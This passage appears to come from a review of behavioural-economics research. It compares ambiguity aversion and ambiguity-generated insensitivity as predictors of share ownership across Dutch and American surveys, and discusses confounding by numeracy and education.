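In theory, ambiguity aversion and insensitivity could both keep people out of the stock market. An averse person dislikes the unknown odds, and an insensitive person doesn't respond enough to evidence that a gain is likely. The surveys differ on which matters more.

In the Dutch urn survey, people with higher ambiguity-generated insensitivity (a) were less likely to own shares or a private business, while ambiguity aversion (b) mattered only for those who perceived share returns as highly ambiguous. In the American data from 2013, by contrast, Dimmock and colleagues found that people with higher b were less likely to own shares and put less of their money into them. A later version of the work, with more than 3,000 respondents, confirmed the link.

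von Gaudecker and colleagues put the two Dutch surveys on a common scale. In the urn survey, a rise of one standard deviation in a went with a 2.8-point lower probability of owning shares or funds, and with all controls the relationship was only marginally significant. In the six-wave panel the effect was about 1 point for the plain a and close to the earlier figure for the a from their error model. For b it was 2.4 points with the plain index and 2.9 with the model. The estimate for b thus hardly depends on how one treats errors, whereas the estimate for a depends on it a great deal.

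The investor survey included questions about particular assets, which should give a sharper test. People with a higher a for an asset were less likely to own it, and people with a higher b were less likely to own Bitcoin. But only about seven of the 295 investors (2.4%) held any cryptocurrency, and about four (1.4%) held a fund that tracked the world index. Far more, 30% of the sample, owned the familiar share, but it was the only asset for which the relationship between a and ownership was not significant. Causation could also run the other way, since people who own an asset tend to follow its price and learn how much it moves.

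### Attitude, numeracy or care?

People with low values of a tend to be more numerate and better educated, and numerate, educated people own more shares for many reasons. In the investor survey, the relationship between a and ownership weakened when the researchers controlled for education and financial literacy. This could mean that a is only a proxy for education and financial literacy. It could also mean that education lowers a and thereby leads people to invest, in which case controlling for education removes part of a's real effect.

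In the six-wave panel, the ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-seeking types are about equally insensitive, and both are far more insensitive than the near-neutral type. If insensitivity kept people from investing, both should own fewer risky assets than the near-neutral type. With controls, only the averse type clearly did, and the share of wealth in risky assets shows the same contrast. This suggests that aversion predicts investment and that high insensitivity alone adds little, although the seekers' liking for ambiguity may have offset the effect of their insensitivity.

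Controls also remove less confounding than they seem to. Suppose shareholding depends on numeracy and not on a at all, numeracy has a correlation of −0.3 with a, and 70% of the variance in the numeracy score reflects true numeracy. Without a control, a will falsely appear to affect shareholding. Controlling for the score still leaves about a third of this false effect, because the score measures numeracy imperfectly. We should therefore expect a small adjusted effect of a even if a had no influence. The same problem applies to care in answering, which most surveys don't measure at all.

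Most of the physicians had doctorates and their average a was still 0.8, which is evidence that a lack of schooling does not fully explain a. Without each person's repeated answers, it is harder to tell whether they were careless.

The investor survey paper suggests giving people financial training and then tracking their a and their investments. Random assignment would show whether training changes behaviour, but training also teaches people about fees, diversification and past returns, any of which could lead them to buy shares even if they respond to likelihood as before. A cleaner test would compare that training with a course that teaches the same financial facts but leaves out practice in judging how likely events are.
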